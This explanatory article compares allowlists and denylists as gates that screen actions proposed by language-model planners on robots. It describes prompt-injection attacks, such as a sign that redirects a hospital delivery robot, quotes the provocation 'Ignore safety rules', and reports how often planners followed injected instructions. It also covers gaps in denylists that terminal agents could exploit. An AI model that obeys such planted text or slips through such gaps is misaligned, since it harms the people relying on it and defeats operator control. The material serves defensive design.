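# Allowlists for robots: permitting approved actions instead of forbidding dangerous ones

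## What an allowlist for a robot contains and where it is enforced

An allowlist for a robot lists the actions the robot may take, and the robot refuses all others. A denylist lists forbidden actions and permits everything else. Computer security has used both for decades, under the older names whitelist and blacklist. A mail filter that blocks known spammers uses a denylist, and an office computer that runs only the programs its administrator has approved uses an allowlist.

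An allowlist is the simplest way to apply default-deny, the rule that a robot refuses an action unless something explicitly permits it. An allowlist and a list of forbidden actions can give the same answer for any action that people considered when writing them, but they differ on actions nobody considered.

The choice between permitting approved actions and forbidding dangerous ones hardly matters for a factory arm that repeats one weld, because its program contains no other action. It matters a good deal for a robot in which a language model, the planner, turns spoken or typed requests into sequences of robot actions, because people will ask for things the manufacturer never tried. A home is an open world, meaning that nobody can list all its objects, situations and requests in advance. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh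 and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its own library of household hazards has this limit. It also notes that checking plans against written constraints catches what the engineer thought of and is "structurally blind to everything else". A rule gap is a harmful action that no written prohibition covers.

People find some rule gaps by accident and others by looking for them. Adversarial prompting uses wording or planted text meant to make the planner propose actions it should not. An attack that overcomes the model's refusals is called a "jailbreak". Someone other than the person giving the orders can supply the text. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) imagines a hospital delivery robot whose camera reads a printed notice redirecting all packages to another nurse station. The planner treats the notice as a change of mission, and the robot sets off.

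### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone says "put the leftovers away" to a household robot with one arm and a camera. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, divide the path from sentence to motion into planning, translation, execution and feedback. The planner receives the sentence together with a description of the kitchen, and might return this:

1. go to the table
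2. pick up the glass container
3. go to the refrigerator
4. open the refrigerator
5. place the container on the middle shelf
6. close the refrigerator

Each line calls a skill, a named routine the robot can execute. In *LAAIR* (2018), a software architecture for interactive robots, a skill can be anything from moving a joint to picking up an object, and every skill must detect and report its own failure. Translation software turns each line into a function call with exact arguments, such as which container and which shelf. The controller then works out the arm's path, avoids collisions and drives the motors.

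A gate can sit between the translated call and the controller. It is a program outside the planner that accepts or refuses each proposed action before the robot moves. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a layer like this that determines whether and under what conditions a proposed action may proceed, handles human approval, and keeps the log.

The plan usually changes during execution, so the gate has to check each step. In *ADM-Planner* (2026), a system for wheeled robots with arms, the model chooses among skills such as navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify, and never generates motor commands. The software commits only the next validated skill, records the result, and then queries the model again with the updated situation. If the refrigerator door jams at step 4, the planner will change the rest of the plan, and a gate that checked only the original six lines would not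 have checked the new steps.

Commercial models fit the same pattern. In Google's *Task orchestration*, a documentation page for the Gemini Robotics ER models, the developer defines a robot interface with two functions, one that moves the arm and one that sets the gripper, and the model calls them in sequence to put a blue block into an orange bowl. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn images and an instruction directly into motor commands. They have no named steps in between, so this kind of gate has nothing to compare with a list.

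### Advice in the prompt, and a gate outside it

The easiest place to put an allowlist is the prompt, the text given to the planner. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) puts an action catalogue there and describes it as defining "the only permitted environment changing operations". Including the catalogue in the prompt makes the listed actions more probable in the model's output. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that prompting cannot enforce anything, since it doesn't prevent the agent from carrying out an action it has chosen. Their paper is conceptual and concerns office software, but there is some evidence from real and simulated robots.

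*Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025) uses a prompt that warns the model not to return an action missing from the list. The prompt also explains that a repeated query means the previous answer was not on the list and the model should choose again.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models mention objects outside a list they have been given. It gave 12 models household tasks along with a list of the objects in the scene and the states each object could take. In the hardest condition, the listed objects were replaced with ones from an unrelated scene, so a model told to put soap in a washing machine might have only a table and a plate to work with. In one of the two simulated environments, 37.6 percent of the objects that Llama-3.3-70B mentioned in this condition were not in the scene, against 1.5 percent when task and scene matched.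 For Gemini 2.0 Flash the figures were 6 percent and zero. These percentages do not carry over to a current planner that has been told what it may do, because the models are old and the list described what was in the room, not what the model was allowed to do. But Gemini kept to the list much better than Llama did, and both strayed from it most when the task called for objects that were not on it.

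Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *ROSClaw*. ROSClaw is software that connects language models to robots running ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. On a small wheeled robot, with GPT-5.2 as the planner, they ran ten provocations such as "Ignore safety rules" ten times each, with the speed limits either included in the prompt or left out. With the limits included, the share of trials with at least one forbidden proposal fell from 12 to 9 percent. In ROSA, a comparable framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it fell from 22 to 14 percent. With 100 trials per condition, both drops could be chance. Even if they are real, most of the forbidden proposals remained.

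The gate in ROSClaw blocked every out-of-policy proposal, but Cardenas and colleagues count a proposal as out of policy when the gate blocks it, so a perfect score is nearly guaranteed by definition. The comparison between planners is more informative. Under identical limits, GPT-5.2 triggered the gate in 9 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 14 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 43 percent. Changing the planner changed how often the robot's software received a forbidden proposal, but it did not change the limits on what reached the motors.

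The gate uses ordinary program code to compare each function call with a list, so persuasive wording cannot affect the comparison. Huang and colleagues document that researchers have repeatedly manipulated language-model planners into producing harmful plans, so the gate must not rely on the planner to propose only safe actions. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore treat the planner as an "untrusted proposal generator". It may suggest any action, but no text in its input can add to the set of permitted actions.

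This holds only if every route to the motors passes through the gate. A gate that checked only speed on the usual channel would miss the same command sent over a different one. The allowlist that Cardenas and colleagues used for their wheeled robot permits velocity commands on one channel, goals for the navigation software, and reading from the odometer, laser scanner and camera. It disables service calls and blocks changes to the robot's parameters. The planner also receives an automatically generated inventory of everything the robot's software offers, which Cardenas and colleagues call "informational, not authorization". The planner must also be unable to alter the gate. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write code can, in principle, bypass checks that run inside its own process.

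An allowlist can be enforced in two other places. One is the step where the model's output is turned into a choice of action. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, found that careful prompting did not confine a model to the skills their robot had. They therefore had the model score every skill on a fixed list, multiplied each score by the estimated chance that the skill would succeed in the current state, and had the robot execute the skill with the highest result. The robot cannot select an unlisted action because the model never scores it, but a manipulated model can still give the top score to the worst skill on the list.

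The other place to enforce an allowlist is lower down, in the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. *SROS2* (2022) presents security tools for ROS 2 that let a developer write a permissions file. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) explains that a program can then communicate only over interfaces approved beforehand. Such a file can cut the planner off from the gripper altogether, but it has no entries for specific objects such as containers or knives.

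A designer can use several of these at once. The prompt of *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant for desktop computers, includes a list of banned actions, which its designers call a soft filter and do not rely on alone. A function then rejects any plan that contains a tool outside a set of eleven. Kaptein and colleagues call this sort of tool check genuine enforcement, but they note that it does not take into account what the agent did earlier, so it does not prevent harm from a combination of permitted actions.

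### Four sizes of entry

How tightly a gate restricts the robot depends on how much each entry specifies. The simplest entry names only a skill, as in *OpenGo* (2026), a robot dog whose language model can select only from predefined and validated skills. Five such entries would be enough for the leftovers (go to, pick up, open, place, close), but they would let the robot pick up a bread knife and place it in a cot. The gate's effect also depends heavily on how the manufacturer has divided up the robot's abilities. An allowlist containing both functions from Google's example, one to move the arm and one to set the gripper, would forbid almost nothing the arm can do.

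An entry can instead pair a skill with an object, such as "pick up the glass container". Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills for a kitchen robot, spanning seven families of skill and 17 objects, which gives an idea of how fast such lists grow. They based the list on common skills that people might ask of such a robot. A list of pairs can leave out the bread knife, but it would still let the robot place the glass container on a lit stove.

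To exclude the stove, the entry needs limits on place, force or state. Huang and colleagues give the standard example of a command to move forward, which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. For the leftovers, the entry might permit placing the container only on a refrigerator shelf, below a set gripping force, and only while the door is open and no hand is inside. Obi and colleagues sort such conditions by when they apply. Guards must hold before an action starts, invariants must hold throughout it, and abort conditions stop the robot immediately when met. These limits make the gate depend on sensors. If the camera misses the hand, the gate will accept the action. Chepuri and Srivastava say that their security proofs do not cover a robot that has mistaken one room for another.

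The largest entry is a task template, which is an approved sequence of skills with blanks for objects, places and limits. One template might read "take [a food container] from [the table or counter] to [a refrigerator shelf], then close the door". It rules out orderings nobody approved, such as one that leaves the refrigerator open. *STAR* (2025) similarly stores plans that a robot has executed successfully and reuses them, so that the robot relies less on the language model. However, it stores plans because they worked, whereas an allowlist requires somebody to judge each template acceptable.

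### What each list leaves possible

To compare denylists and allowlists exactly, let *H* be the harmful actions a robot can perform and *U* the useful, harmless ones. Let *D* be the actions a denylist forbids and *P* the actions an allowlist permits.

- Under the denylist, the harmful actions in *H* − *D* remain possible. These are its rule gaps.
- Under the allowlist, the harmful actions in *P* ∩ *H* remain possible, and the robot loses the useful actions in *U* − *P*.

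Shrinking *P* ∩ *H* is easier than shrinking *H* − *D*, because the author checks entries already written instead of imagining harms, though people make mistakes in checking too. The loss *U* − *P* adds to what the robot already cannot do. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that planners that compose ready-made skills cannot support a task whose skill is missing from the library. When entries carry limits, the sets also change from moment to moment. Chepuri and Srivastava write the permitted set as a function of the robot's state and the time, so placing the container can belong to *P* while the refrigerator door is open and drop out when it closes.

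The numbers in this example are invented. A robot has 12 skills and its kitchen holds 200 objects, which makes 2,400 pairs of skill and object. For simplicity, 60 pairs are always harmful and the rest are always harmless. A denylist that bans the 40 harmful pairs its writer identified leaves the other 20 possible. An allowlist that approves 300 pairs, 2 percent of them by mistake, permits 6 harmful pairs. It also permits 294 of the 2,340 harmless pairs and blocks the other 2,046. Many of those are pointless, such as opening a spoon, so 2,046 is an upper bound on *U* − *P* and probably far above it.

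To match the allowlist, the denylist's author would have to find 54 of the 60 harmful pairs. The allowlist is safer mainly because it is short, and careful selection adds little. Harmful pairs make up 2.5 percent of all pairs, so 300 chosen at random would include 7 or 8 of them, compared with the 6 that the allowlist's author missed. Each useful pair added to the list is another chance for error. The pairs people want may also be riskier than average, since a working kitchen needs knives and hot pans.

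Then someone brings home a 201st object, which adds 12 pairs that neither author has seen. The denylist permits all 12 until somebody bans them, while the allowlist refuses all 12, including the useful ones, until somebody approves them.

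## The case for a standing list of approved actions

A standing allowlist is written and checked before the robot starts work, and stays the same from one task to the next. The main argument for it is that people notice its omissions sooner than they would notice a denylist's. If the author of an allowlist forgets the butter dish, the robot refuses the first time someone asks it to put the butter away, the person complains, and somebody adds the dish. If the author of a denylist forgets the kitchen blowtorch, the robot can work normally for months, and nobody learns of the gap until it picks up the blowtorch, by accident or because someone has manipulated its planner.

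By 1975 computer scientists called this remedy fail-safe defaults. They were thinking of shared computers, where one user might try to read another's files. The underlying idea, default-deny, is to refuse anything that hasn't been explicitly permitted, and it goes back at least to 1965. If a mechanism that grants permission contains a mistake, the result is usually a refusal, which legitimate users soon run into. A mistake in a mechanism that withholds permission usually lets something through, and ordinary use doesn't reveal it because ordinary users don't try the things the mechanism is there to stop.

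An allowlist's author also has to justify each action the robot may take, while a denylist's author has to justify each prohibition. In a large system there will always be actions that nobody considered, and a denylist permits them by default.

This argument applies to actions left off the list, not to harmful actions approved by mistake. In the invented kitchen, the allowlist's author approved 6 harmful pairs, and these errors produce no warning, just as a gap in a denylist produces none.

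A refusal can also do more harm with a robot than with a file system. When a computer refuses to open a file, nothing else changes. If a robot has lifted a pan of boiling water and the gate then blocks "place", the robot is left holding the pan. A robot's allowlist therefore needs a few actions that are always allowed, such as setting an object down on the nearest clear surface. It also helps if the gate checks the whole plan before the first step, as well as each step during execution.

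### How many gaps denylists have in practice

The best evidence on gaps in denylists comes from software. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) studied the denylists that programmers write for terminal agents, AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that work by running commands on a computer. Such an agent usually has a denylist of forbidden commands, an allowlist of commands it may run without asking, and a rule that sends everything else to the user or to another language model for approval. Users approve nearly every request, so the denylist provides most of the protection.

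Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The lists contained 13,332 rules, or about eight each. It was impractical to ask every author what they had meant to prevent, so Chen and Lin inferred it from the lists. If a list blocked at least one command for deleting certain files, they assumed that the author wanted to prevent those files from being deleted. They did this for seven file operations, including reading, overwriting, copying and deleting.

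They then looked for other commands on a standard Linux installation that had the same effect but that the list did not block. A language model proposed candidates from the manuals. A program ran each candidate in an isolated copy of the system and checked whether the effect had occurred. If it had not, the model got up to five attempts to correct the command before the program discarded it.

For each of the seven operations, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists that blocked one way of doing it left another way open. The true figures can only be higher, because the language model will have missed some commands. Lists from the most popular projects did better on four of the operations, but more than 44 percent still had gaps on those four, and there were only 11 such lists. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code, and reported it to the company.

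They tested three explanations for the gaps:

- Authors may not know the commands they leave out. For every operation except deletion, rarely used commands were clearly more likely to get past the lists than popular ones, which fits this explanation.
- Authors may leave out commands with several uses on purpose, because they need them for harmless work. Commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands that could perform only one.
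- The dangerous use may be hard to see from the command's usual purpose. Chen and Lin rejected this. Among commands whose short public help page mentions the operation, 40.1 percent were a way around some list, against 5.7 percent of the others.

The evidence for the last two explanations is weaker than it appears from the numbers. A command that can do more things has more chances to get past some list, whatever anyone intended. A command whose help page mentions an operation is also naturally more likely to be able to perform it.

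To block reading completely, an author would have to add an average of 217 commands to a list, compared with an average of only 3 to block changes to a file's access settings. Fully blocking every operation that a list had set out to block would take 180 additions on average and 603 in the worst case.

How much the gaps in a denylist matter depends on its purpose. Some denylists may be meant only to stop an agent from deleting something by mistake, and blocking the commands the agent normally uses may be enough for that. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who controls what the agent proposes and has read the denylist, so one gap is enough for an attack to succeed. This assumption is realistic because many projects publish the list along with their code.

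Chen and Lin did not test allowlists, so their results do not show that allowlists work better. A command with several uses would be a problem on an allowlist too, because permitting it for one use would permit the others.

### What carries over to robots

The percentages do not apply to robots with few skills. A Linux installation has hundreds of commands, many of which overlap, whereas the manufacturer of a robot with 12 skills could check in an afternoon which ones can spill water. The low figure for changing access settings suggests that people can complete a denylist when only a few commands have the effect they want to prevent.

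But the robot can do many more things once it applies its skills to objects. Suppose a denylist forbids the robot to drop glasses, so that it won't break them. The robot can still sweep a glass off the table with a cloth, close a drawer on it, or set a cast-iron pan on top of it. Whoever writes the list wants to prevent an outcome but can only list actions, and many different actions lead to the same outcome. The software denylists had so many gaps for the same reason. It applies at least as strongly to robots, because people keep bringing home new objects, much as software updates keep adding new commands.

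Gaps are also harder to find in a kitchen. Chen and Lin could restore their test system after every command, and their search took three hours and cost 25 dollars in model fees. Nobody can restore a real kitchen after each broken glass. A simulated kitchen can be reset, but the results are only as good as the simulator's model of how glass, water and cloth behave. The entries on an allowlist are harder to test for the same reasons, though there are fewer of them.

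### Skill libraries and message channels

Robots had closed lists of skills before anyone proposed such lists as a defence against attackers. Ahn and colleagues gave their 2022 system, SayCan, a fixed list to keep the language model from choosing tasks the robot could not do, such as mopping the floor without a mop.

One point in favour of standing lists is that a robot that already chooses from a skill library needs little new engineering to get one. Somebody still has to go through the library and remove the skills that the robot performs well but that are too risky, such as picking up knives.

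ROS 2 uses permissions files for security. Programs on a robot exchange messages over named channels called topics. One program might publish camera images on one topic, while the motor program subscribes to another for speed commands. The ROS 2 design page on access control describes a "deny by default" policy whose rules a program cannot change for itself.

ROS's *Setting access controls* explains the permissions file for an example program called talker. The file lists the topics on which talker may publish, adds routine permissions that every program needs, and ends with a default of DENY. The developer signs the file with a private key so that nobody without the key can add a topic undetected.

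ROS 2 can also restrict a program to one domain, a group of programs that exchange messages only among themselves. A developer could put the planner in one domain and the motors in another, with the gate as the only program in both. The planner could then reach the motors only through the gate.

These permissions control which programs may send messages on which channel, but not what those messages make the robot do. A planner allowed to publish on the gripper's topic can close the gripper on a sponge or on a child's finger. Channel permissions can prevent commands from bypassing a gate that checks objects and places, but they cannot replace that gate.

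Even a list of channels is hard to write by hand. *SROS* (2016), which added security to the first version of ROS, calls writing a flawless set of permissions "a daunting task". Its developers therefore had the software generate the permissions from a demonstration by logging which channels each program used. With a similar tool in *SROS2*, the developer starts the robot's programs on a controlled network with security switched off, then runs a single command that writes a policy from what is running.

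Permissions recorded this way illustrate fail-safe defaults. If the robot never used its charging dock during the demonstration, the permission for docking is missing, and docking fails the first time the robot needs it. The *SROS* tools log such failed attempts, which the developer can use to add the missing permission.

However, the tool permits everything the robot's programs did during the demonstration, necessary or not, so somebody still has to read the file and judge whether each permission is a good idea.

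### Skill packages with declared permissions

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software architecture that attaches permissions to the skills themselves. A robot gains skills by installing packages, much as a phone gains abilities through apps. One package is for making dumplings, and another is for clearing and wiping a table.

Each package has a manifest, a file that lists its name, version, abilities, required hardware and the other packages it depends on. The package also declares its permissions. For example, it might be allowed to read the positions of objects but not to command the arm directly. Before installation, a program checks that the package is complete and compatible with the rest of the system. Activating the package makes its skills available to the robot, and deactivating it withdraws them without removing the package.

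Declaring a permission does not grant it. That decision belongs to the runtime, the layer of software that acts as the gate. When the planner requests a skill, the gate makes three checks:

1. It looks for an override, meaning a rule that the robot's operator has set.
2. It compares the request with the permissions that the package declares. A dumpling skill fails here if the robot requests it while using the table-cleaning package.
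3. It checks the skill's risk level and its actuator scope, meaning which moving parts or tools the skill may use.

Qin and colleagues write the rule as Π(*a*) = *a* if action *a* satisfies all policies, and Π(*a*) = ⊥ otherwise, where ⊥ means the gate blocks the action. The policies are separate from the packages, so a family with a toddler could use the same table-cleaning package as an office but under stricter policies.

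They tested the gate on a simulated robot arm with 18 types of request, 100 times each. Some requests were valid. Others called for a knife that the rules blocked, had a high risk level, used a skill from the wrong package, or named a skill that does not exist. The gate made no errors in 1,800 checks. Every invalid request went through when the gate was switched off.

Qin and colleagues point out that this result is "deterministic by construction". As in the ROSClaw test, the gate's own rules determine which requests count as invalid, so a perfect score shows only that the programmers implemented the rules correctly. Repeating the same request 100 times adds little when the answer cannot vary, so the test is better described as 18 checks than as 1,800.

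Their results on how the gate affects performance are more informative. The robot completed three simulated tasks (making dumplings, cleaning a table and fetching an object) in all 100 trials of each, both with the gate and without it, although the packages already contained every skill these tasks needed. Each check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so the gate didn't noticeably slow the robot.

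The experiments leave out most of what makes a home difficult. The planner followed fixed rules instead of using a language model, and nobody tried to trick it. The configuration had two packages with 12 skills in total, and Qin and colleagues have not tested the system with 50 packages and hundreds of skills.

They also say the gate checks access to resources, not the meaning of a task. They blocked the knife in their test by treating it as an actuator. Without a rule like that, the gate would presumably treat a general "pick up" skill the same way for a bread knife as for a sponge. A separate component checks conditions before and after a task, but it belongs to the same layer as the planner, so it lacks the gate's independence.

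The allowlist's safety also depends on who writes the packages. In another test, Qin and colleagues added a package while the robot was running, and the system accepted it every time because it accepts any correctly formatted package. If people can install packages from many developers, the robot's allowlist grows with each installation, and a careless or malicious developer can declare more permissions than the skills need. The operator's override could catch this only if the operator has thought of a rule that applies. Qin and colleagues leave trust in shared packages to future work.

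### Reviewing a finite list

All these systems enforce whatever rules people write. If the list permits the robot to put plastic containers on the stove, even a gate that works perfectly will allow it. Advocates of standing lists accept this but argue that people can review and test a finite list.

Suppose it takes ten minutes to test one pair of skill and object on a real robot in the invented kitchen. Testing the 300 approved pairs would take 50 hours. The denylist bans 40 pairs and leaves 2,360 open, which would take about 393 hours to test, plus two hours for each new object someone brings home.

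A manufacturer can do the 50 hours of work once and use the list on every robot of the same model. It can sign the list, as developers do with ROS 2 permissions files, so that the robots enforce the version the reviewers approved. If an entry changes, the reviewers can retest it. After an accident, investigators can find which entry permitted the action and who approved it.

The gate also has to be simple enough to review. Security engineers have long advised keeping protective mechanisms small, because a flaw that lets too much through does not show up in normal use, so someone has to find it by inspecting the code. A program that looks up an action in a list is about as small as a gate can be. A gate that also has to recognise hands, flames and full glasses is much larger, and inspecting its code will not reveal every error it can make.

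The ten-minute test covers each pair on its own, but a robot performs actions in sequence. A list of 300 entries allows 90,000 sequences of two actions and 27 million of three, which is more than anyone will test. The list may reasonably include switching on a hotplate and putting down a tea towel, but doing both in the same place is dangerous. Approving task templates instead of single actions reduces the number of possible sequences, but it also limits what the robot can do.

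Some entries are also much harder to review than others. "Move the arm to this position" resembles the software commands with several uses, because the same movement can wipe a table or knock over a candle. A reviewer will learn very little about it from ten minutes of testing. "Wipe the table with light pressure while no one is within reach" is much easier to assess. A standing list therefore works best when its entries are narrow, even though it then needs more of them.

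Narrow entries also follow from the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage if the program makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it, and leaves fewer permissions to audit. An international group of researchers, developers and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 included least privilege among ten principles for managing AI agents. Authorities in Singapore and China also recommend it, although it is not yet legally required.

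This supports an allowlist over a denylist, but the Singapore group asks for more than a standing list can provide. In its version of the principle, an agent should have only the permissions it needs for its current task, and these should change with the task. A household robot may need to open the medicine cabinet when someone asks for a plaster. Under a standing list, it keeps that permission while folding laundry, and removing it would require permissions written for each task.

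## The case for permissions written for each task

In the invented kitchen, putting the leftovers away requires six of the 300 approved pairs of skill and object, but the other 294 remain permitted for the whole job. The list also omits the butter dish, so the robot refuses to touch it even when the request is reasonable. A standing list like this permits more than any one job needs and still omits actions that some jobs require. The alternative is to write a permission for each task and let it expire when the task ends.

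If the list's 6 harmful pairs are spread evenly across it, a permission for six of the list's pairs includes 0.12 harmful ones on average, while the standing list always permits all 6. The difference matters most against an attacker, who can pick the worst permitted pair, and less for accidents, because the robot is about to use the pairs that remain.

Computer scientists have recommended limiting permissions to the task at hand since at least 1975, but organisations rarely do this for their staff. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that reissuing an employee's permissions for every task would take too much time, so companies grant permissions by role and leave them in place. An AI agent's task arrives as text, which software can turn into a permission almost immediately. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) argues that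 no fixed policy works well for an assistant with many purposes. It proposes generating a separate policy for each purpose, listing the harmless actions and blocking all others.

A permission can carry its own limits. In *AgentCap* (2026), a system for software agents, each permission names one action, one resource, an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. An agent may pass a permission to another, but only for the same action and resource, and the new permission cannot expire later or allow more uses. Each transfer also reduces the number of further transfers allowed, so a permission cannot be passed on indefinitely.

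### A signed mission for a hospital delivery

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, applies the idea to robots. In its main example, a hospital operator asks a robot to carry a medicine package, P1, from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Software called the mission compiler turns the request into a structured record, the mission.

| Field | Hospital delivery |
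|---|---|
| Actions | drive, carry the package, use the obstacle sensors |
| Objects | package P1, with no substitute |
| Regions | Desk A, the public corridor, Station 101 |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| Limits | for example, a maximum speed |
| State conditions | for example, release the package only at Station 101 |

The last two rows are illustrative because the example gives no values for them. The mission leaves out private offices and video recording, so the gate blocks both.

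The compiler may use a language model to draft the fields. A program then checks the draft for missing or malformed entries, and the operator reviews it. For example, "Bring the package to the office" is not ready to sign until somebody specifies which package and which office. Once the operator confirms the draft, the system signs it with the operator's private key. Changing any field invalidates the signature, and nobody without the key can create a valid new one.

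The mission also names one robot, because permission to move an object allows much more on an industrial arm than on a small service robot. The gate keeps a record of finished and revoked missions so that nobody can reuse them. Riskier actions need more approvals. One operator can approve driving along a public corridor, but entering a restricted area may also need a supervisor's approval.

During the delivery, the planner may propose actions as program code, structured function calls or ordinary sentences. Software converts each proposal into a normalised action, which is a record with fixed fields. These fields cover the type of action, the object, the start and destination, numbers such as speed and force, the tool, and the source of the information. If a protected field is missing or ambiguous, the software refuses the action or asks for clarification. It must not replace an unknown object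 with the nearest one it recognises.

After verifying the signature, the gate compares the normalised action with the mission:

Auth(*M*, *a*, *s*, *t*) = *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₘ

Here *M* is the mission, *a* the action, *s* the state of the robot and its surroundings, and *t* the time. Each *C* is one check, and ∧ means "and". The checks cover the robot's identity, the expiry time, the action and tool, the object, the places, the numerical limits, the state conditions and the source of the information. If any check fails, the gate blocks the action.

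Halfway along the corridor, the camera captures the notice redirecting packages to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, outdated or malicious. The planner treats it as a new instruction and generates a plan to drive there. The gate blocks the plan because the signed destination is Station 101.

Every piece of information carries a label recording where it entered the system. Text seen by the camera, speech near the robot, retrieved documents and the planner's own output count as observations. The planner can use them to choose a route around a blocked corridor, but they cannot change any field of the mission. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can do that, by signing a new version. Even if a nurse in the corridor correctly tells the robot that Station 101 has closed, the gate refuses a route to Station 103 until the operator signs a mission for that station.

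A separate safety gate checks for collisions, excessive speed and other physical dangers, and the robot moves only if both gates accept. The drive to Station 103 would be safe, so the safety gate alone would allow it. If a patient steps in front of the robot on its way to Station 101, the mission still permits driving, so the safety gate has to stop the robot.

### Why the planner cannot widen its own permission

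Let *P*(*M*, *s*, *t*) be the set of actions that mission *M* permits in state *s* at time *t*. The non-escalation lemma that Chepuri and Srivastava prove says that for every action *a* the gate accepts,

*a* ∈ *P*(*M*, *s*, *t*).

Nothing the planner writes can add an action to the permitted set *P*. The gate accepts an action *a* only if it belongs to *P*. The planner supplies *a* and nothing else, and it cannot change the mission *M*, because a changed mission needs a new signature and the planner does not have the key. The state and the time come from sensors and a clock that the proof assumes are trustworthy.

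If every action in a plan passes the gate, the whole plan stays within the mission. Two permitted actions could still cause harm in combination, but a short mission leaves fewer combinations. Six permitted actions allow 36 sequences of two, while the kitchen's 300 actions allow 90,000.

The lemma would also hold for a standing list behind the same gate, since the planner could not sign changes to that list either. But the mission permits fewer actions, and they are tied to what the operator asked for. A standing list for a delivery robot would presumably include both nurse stations, so the notice would have succeeded.

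The proof also assumes that the gate's program is correct and that the normalised action describes what the robot will physically do. If the software records two different commands as the same action, the gate may approve the wrong one.

If a mission expires, the robot could be left stranded in a corridor or holding something heavy. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. These actions are in effect a very short standing allowlist, which even a system built on task permissions needs.

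### Evidence from 240 attack trials

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two planners, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open-source model Qwen2.5 7B. In each trial, the planner received a legitimate mission along with text from an untrusted source, such as a sign or an audio transcript, meant to change the mission. The six kinds of change included a different destination, a different object and a higher numerical limit. Half the trials used fixed wording for the attack, and in the other half a second model revised the wording based on the planner's reply.

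| Planner | Wording of the attack | Planner followed it | Gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The planner did not follow the attack in the other 131 trials, so those trials provide no evidence about the gate. The lemma predicts the 109 refusals, so, like the perfect scores for ROSClaw and AEROS, they mainly show that the programmers implemented the rules correctly.

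A planner that resists one kind of manipulation may be vulnerable to another. Claude changed the destination in only 1 of 20 trials but accepted a substitute object in 17 of 20, which in a hospital could mean the wrong medicine.

Chepuri and Srivastava also wrote eleven unauthorised actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. They designed the unauthorised actions to be physically harmless, so the safety gate alone accepted all eleven. With both gates in place, the system refused all eleven unauthorised actions and accepted all seven legitimate ones.

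Seven legitimate actions are too few to estimate how often the gate would block legitimate work. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate actions would still accept seven in a row about 13 percent of the time. The tests also used no physical or simulated robot, and the gate checked only written descriptions of actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary.

### Other ways to fit permissions to the situation

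SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues built, starts from hazards instead of permitted actions. A language model receives the command with descriptions of the scene, the user and the robot. It looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person being served, and lists any missing information that matters. Software then matches each hazard to a template written by people, which sets out how to prevent it. Fixed rules produce one of three outcomes:

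- SafeGate rejects the command if it finds a severe hazard that no condition could prevent, as with throwing a knife at someone.
- It defers if critical information is missing or if it has no template for a hazard. It then asks the user a question or asks them to add a template.
- Otherwise it authorises the command with a contract, which combines the guards, invariants and abort conditions from the matching templates.

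A program checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves. A monitor checks again before and after each action, and if it finds a violation, it stops the robot and blocks all further actions.

SafeGate writes a new contract for each task, but it authorises a command unless a rule gives a reason to stop it, rather than denying by default. If the model misses a hazard, the contract has no condition against it. SafeGate might therefore allow an action that nobody had thought about, which AuthGuard-R would refuse.

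On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 92.8 percent of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems check plans against written constraints. Of the unsafe commands, SELP authorised 26 and RoboGuard authorised 39. Obi and colleagues wrote both the first templates and the benchmark, which may have helped SafeGate. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, but that test included no safe tasks, so a robot that refused everything would have scored the same. Obi and colleagues report their trials on a real robot only in general terms.

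*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (April 2026) describes a runtime-governance framework that varies permissions by environment. Experts write one set of rules for simulation and a stricter set for rooms that the robot shares with people. The gate can allow an action, refuse it, refer it to a person, or modify it, for instance by reducing the force of a grasp. While the robot works, a program called the watcher monitors force, speed and the surroundings, and can pause the robot when someone walks into its path. A task permission needs a similar monitor, because an operator who signs a mission cannot know who will be in the corridor ten minutes later.

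In 1,000 simulated trials, the framework stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions before they started. Static rules stopped 59.5 percent, missing violations that depended on context, such as entering a forbidden zone or acting without a person's approval. These results support fitting permissions to the situation, but not necessarily to the task, because a robot in a shared room would have the same permissions whether it was folding laundry or fetching medicine.

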